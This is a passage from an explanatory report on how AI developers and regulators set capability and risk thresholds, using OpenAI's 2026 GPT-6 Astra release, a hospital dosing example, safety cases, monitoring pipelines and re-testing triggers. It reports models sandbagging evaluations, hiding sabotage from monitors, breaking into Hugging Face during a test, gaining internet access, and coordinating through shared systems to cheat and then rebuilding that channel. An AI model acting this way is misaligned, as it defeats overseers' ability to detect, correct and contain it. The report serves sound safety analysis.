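The fixed date matters because small increases can compound across releases. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a factor of 1.3 over the previous model (an invented figure). No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the chance is 3.7 times what it was. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing a model with the tools a person already has. That comparison shows what one release adds, but it can hide the total increase over several releases.

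A company must also choose a test that matches the threshold. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. Yet the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant effect on completing the core tasks. OpenAI's tier concerns creating a threat, so the laboratory trial is the closer match. But such trials are slow, and a company that waits for the results may be about to release its next model by the time they arrive.

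When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model crossed a capability threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. This rule requires evidence that the model lacks the ability, which is sensible because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence of inability. Several companies did the same in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

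### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI used the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* to decide what to do with Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company gets from tests to a decision. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. Senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

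For hacking, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

| 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Tightened security, paused internal work that fell short and monitored Astra whenever it acted as an agent |
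| 18 August | Its training environments needed stronger protection | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, but its safeguards were sufficient | Announced that few people would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first |
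| 3 September | | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The 7 August conclusion in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came from a few days of early tests and expert judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show the limit of a model's ability, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did well again, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

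Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer once someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are much closer to the threshold than the benchmark score is. OpenAI still had to decide whether success against these targets counted as success against "many" systems, and it chose the more cautious answer.

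The case for the safeguards is harder to judge. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. OpenAI also has other defences, including automatic filters and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. These should make repeated attempts harder, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show by how much.

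OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without being told to. It gave the model very hard or impossible tasks and left tempting targets nearby that it could break into instead of doing the work. Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If there were 100 tests, the rule of three would put the upper limit on Astra's rate at 3%, provided Astra behaves the same way outside tests.

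That condition is in some doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol, but that evidence may be less reliable because Astra is better than Sol at fooling testers when it tries.

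The thresholds clearly affected what OpenAI did, since it delayed work and spent a lot on security. The final judgement is the weak point, because OpenAI defines Critical in some detail but sets no number for when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is its standard for release. An outsider can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would also have been enough.

The thresholds also had a gap. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development applied only to models rated Critical, and Astra was the first to receive that rating. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July had therefore not triggered the rule, and they did their damage in a test, before any decision about release. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs a broader approach than its current framework.

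### Thresholds for risk

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might set a risk threshold under which a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the outcome people care about, but harder to apply because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also argue that regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, and that these should play a more direct role if estimates improve.

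The hospital can work backwards from the harm it will accept. Suppose it accepts at most one injury from a wrong dose in five years, or 912,500 letters. As before, one missed error in 50 injures a patient.

| Wrong doses that doctors miss | Highest acceptable rate of wrong doses in drafts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,825 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 9,125 |

The limit on harm is the same in both rows, but the assistant has to be five times as accurate if doctors check badly. Both accuracy requirements are much stricter than the 1 in 500 that the hospital got by matching its existing letters. On the same assumptions, those letters already injure about 3.6 patients in five years. "No worse than now" and "safe enough" can be different standards, so someone has to choose between them.

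The same calculation is harder for a developer, which lacks data like the hospital's. Suppose the developer will accept a 20% rise in the expected loss from one kind of attack. In SaferAI's pilot, that would let the chance of success at one step rise from 25% without AI to 30% with it. By Group B's estimates, a model that can solve the 123-minute task would stay within that limit, but by Group A's, even one that can solve the 42-minute task would exceed it. The risk threshold makes the company's tolerance clear, but the capability threshold still depends on which experts' estimates it uses.

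OpenAI's governance framework sets only part of a risk threshold. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, because "material" could mean a chance of one in 100 or one in 10,000.

### Do the companies' frameworks lower safety standards?

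In their 2025 paper on AI and national security, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that societies already have established limits on acceptable risk, which grew out of Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. Defence and other safety-critical systems still have to meet these limits. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced the established methods and terms with vague ones, and they call this "safety revisionism". They think talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to humanity has made weaker standards seem acceptable. They also think people outside the industry should decide how much danger to human life is tolerable.

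OpenAI defined the Critical level, ran most of the tests and decided that the remaining risk was low enough. In established risk management, an organisation decides what risk is acceptable during planning, before it begins any analysis. Ziosi and colleagues find that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

Companies can reply that they have to act on what they can measure. Nobody can yet show that a language model causes fewer than one death in a million hours of use, so a company that needed such a figure would have no basis for its decisions. But a company can find out within days whether a model breaks into a browser. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls based on such tests, without waiting for an estimate of how many attacks Astra might cause.

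Khlaaf and West's best argument is that in aviation or nuclear power, a maker who cannot show that a system is safe enough is not allowed to use it, even if they have measured something easier. That rule seems right for a model that helps choose military targets or control a reactor, where an established standard already exists. It is less clearly right for a general chatbot, which has no agreed standard to meet and whose harms depend on how millions of people use it. A company could reasonably use capability thresholds to decide when to take precautions, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a system is safe for a particular job.

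### What the rules require

Regulators in Europe and California have now turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into obligations, mostly for the developers of the largest models.

| Rule | What developers should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Model how serious harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity | Which methods count as "state of the art" |
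| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk, including how they set and assess thresholds; report critical safety incidents | Which thresholds to use, and how to test for them |
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | Consider suggested actions for 12 kinds of risk, such as setting minimum performance levels for a launch decision | Whether to follow it at all, and what the levels should be |

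The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Jackson and colleagues point out that Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for state-of-the-art methods without defining them. There is no consensus on what those methods are. Under Measure 3.4, companies can express a risk estimate as a probability, a risk matrix like the one for Codex, or a plain rating such as "moderate", so two companies could both comply with estimates that can't be compared.

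The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may find it hard to prove that a company's risk model was inadequate while experts disagree about what makes one adequate.

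In California, large developers must publish their frameworks and follow them, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, and a detailed method written into law today could soon be out of date. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

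This is a fair reason to leave the method open, provided somebody does the checking. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports, and that it needs more capacity for evaluation. In Britain, the AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks. The institute wants to help the industry develop better practices but does not seek to impose requirements.

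The hospital's assistant falls largely outside the EU Code and SB 53, which deal with disasters. A wrong dose that kills one patient would be far below the 50 deaths in OpenAI's definition. NIST's profile is more useful because its 12 risks include confidently stated false content, but the hospital still has to choose its own acceptance level.

### From a score to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the paper called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new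 abilities keep appearing as models improve.

By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes them along with two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

The hospital's version might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 draft in 500 has a wrong dose of a high-risk drug | No such error in 1,500 drafts | The test included few rheumatology patients |
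| Doctors catch at least 9 in 10 of these errors | Planted errors during ordinary shifts | Doctors guessed when the test was running |
| The assistant on the wards is the one that the hospital tested | The supplier's record of versions | The supplier changed the model without saying so |

If all three claims are true, and doctors catch the assistant's real errors as often as the planted ones, at most one signed letter in 5,000 has a wrong dose, which is the rate in the hospital's existing letters. The test score supports only the first claim. A manager who sees the whole argument can ask about the other two, and about the assumption that doctors catch real errors as often as planted ones.

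Each claim is another place where the argument can fail. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of the three claims, and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 86% confident that all three are true. Writing the case down makes this doubt harder to overlook, but doesn't remove it.

A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong, especially if its writers want to launch the system. It covers the risks they chose to include, and a reader can easily mistake a thorough treatment of those risks for a complete one. Outside review helps, but reviewers need access. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, explains in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system a company tested is the one it is running, or that the test records are complete. OpenAI reports in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has started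 to let four organisations work inside the company to assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. This could meet part of Tang's objection, though the public would still depend on what those assessors can see and publish.

### Margins and layers

Even a good safety case covers only the hazards that its writers thought of. Risk analysts often calculate total risk by adding up every possible event:

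total yearly risk = (frequency of event 1 × its damage) + (frequency of event 2 × its damage) + …

An event that nobody has listed adds nothing to the estimated total risk, however dangerous it is. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) therefore recommends strategies that reduce risk without a complete list. It draws on a catalogue of more than 100 such strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields, including safety margins, layered defences, early detection and careful prototyping.

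There is little evidence that the catalogue works for language models. In one project to reduce false answers from a system that searches documents, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. This shows that the catalogue can give engineers ideas, but not that the system made fewer mistakes as a result.

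A safety margin is the simplest of these strategies. Lift designers don't know exactly how people will load a lift, so they make it strong enough to carry much more than its stated limit. Similarly, the hospital could require at most one wrong dose in 1,000 drafts, although its calculation allows one in 500. The signed letters would then still be acceptable even if doctors missed one error in five instead of one in ten, whatever the reason. But this margin protects only against more wrong doses, not against other kinds of error, such as a letter that contains another patient's diagnosis.

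OpenAI's rule about thresholds it cannot rule out also provides a safety margin. It worked well with Astra, because OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before concluding that the model was Critical. Judging by the laboratory trial with novices, the 2025 precautions for biological weapons may have been unnecessary, but the trial was too small to settle the matter.

Layered safeguards help when one of them fails for an unexpected reason. For Astra, OpenAI combines refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and limits on who gets the most dangerous abilities. A filter would reduce the 8.5% to less than 1% if it caught 90% of the requests that got past Astra's refusals, but it might catch fewer if the same wording gets past both. Gutfraind and Bier recommend using several different kinds of filter for this reason.

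The Hugging Face attack shows that layers of protection can also fail because they are not in use. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but they were not in place during that evaluation. Afterwards, OpenAI began to build network controls meant to keep a single break-in from opening a route to the internet. A research model still gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without any live internet access, which is cruder than guarding a connection but depends less on predicting how a model might get out.

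### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to follow this with a wider programme for people who defend computer systems.

The hospital could start with one ward that sends 40 letters a day. Suppose the assistant has an unknown fault that affects one letter in 1,000, and staff notice it ten days after it first appears. The ward sends 400 letters in that time, so the fault will probably not affect another patient. If every ward had started at once, the hospital would have sent 5,000 letters in those ten days and should have expected five more faulty letters.

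Releasing a model in stages helps only if someone notices the fault before the next stage, and OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did not reveal the problem. The developer also needs to be able to withdraw a faulty model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a developer that lets people download a model cannot recall the copies.

Monitoring catches some failures that testers did not foresee, if the monitor can recognise them. Suppose an update raises the rate of wrong doses to one draft in 100, and the hospital audits 20 drafts a day. The hospital will take five days on average to find the first error, and by then the assistant will have written about 25 wrong drafts. Auditing 100 drafts a day would cut the average to one day but take five times the work.

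OpenAI's monitoring has similar trade-offs. Simple detectors scan each piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated in August that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. A fast-moving agent could do a lot of damage in that hour. OpenAI can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so most of any delay is likely to come from deciding to give the order.

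Published evidence on how well monitoring works is encouraging but limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved inside the company and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, missing only ones that OpenAI judged minor. The test covered only cases OpenAI already knew about, and Astra's ability to hide its reasoning when asked suggests that the same monitors could do worse against a model trying to avoid them.

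### When to test again

A decision to release a model may need revisiting when the evidence for it goes out of date. OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model covered by the EU rules if it has good reason to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, a new use or connection that increases the risk, and a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if, for example, the model's abilities have not materially changed or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

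The hospital can draw up its own list, and it doesn't have to repeat every test each time.

| What changes | What the hospital should repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All the tests of drafts, and the test with planted errors |
| The rheumatology ward joins | The test for wrong doses, with that ward's records |
| The assistant can now order tablets | The hazard analysis first, because a wrong order may not wait for a signature |
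| Doctors start asking it for treatment advice | The decision about what the assistant is for |
| A wrong letter injures a patient | The part of the safety case that failed, and any claim that depended on it |
| Nothing obvious for six months | The test with planted errors, because doctors may have stopped checking |

The last row is necessary because some changes happen too slowly to set off an alarm, as when a doctor gradually stops reading the drafts.

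A trigger also fails if people treat the event as a small technical problem. CSIS cites a timeline of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Models in training had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they used shared computer systems to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI discovered the coordination when it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their channel for coordinating, and they later used it during the attack. An outage that reveals models working together to cheat is a good reason to repeat the hazard analysis, even if engineers can fix the outage quickly.
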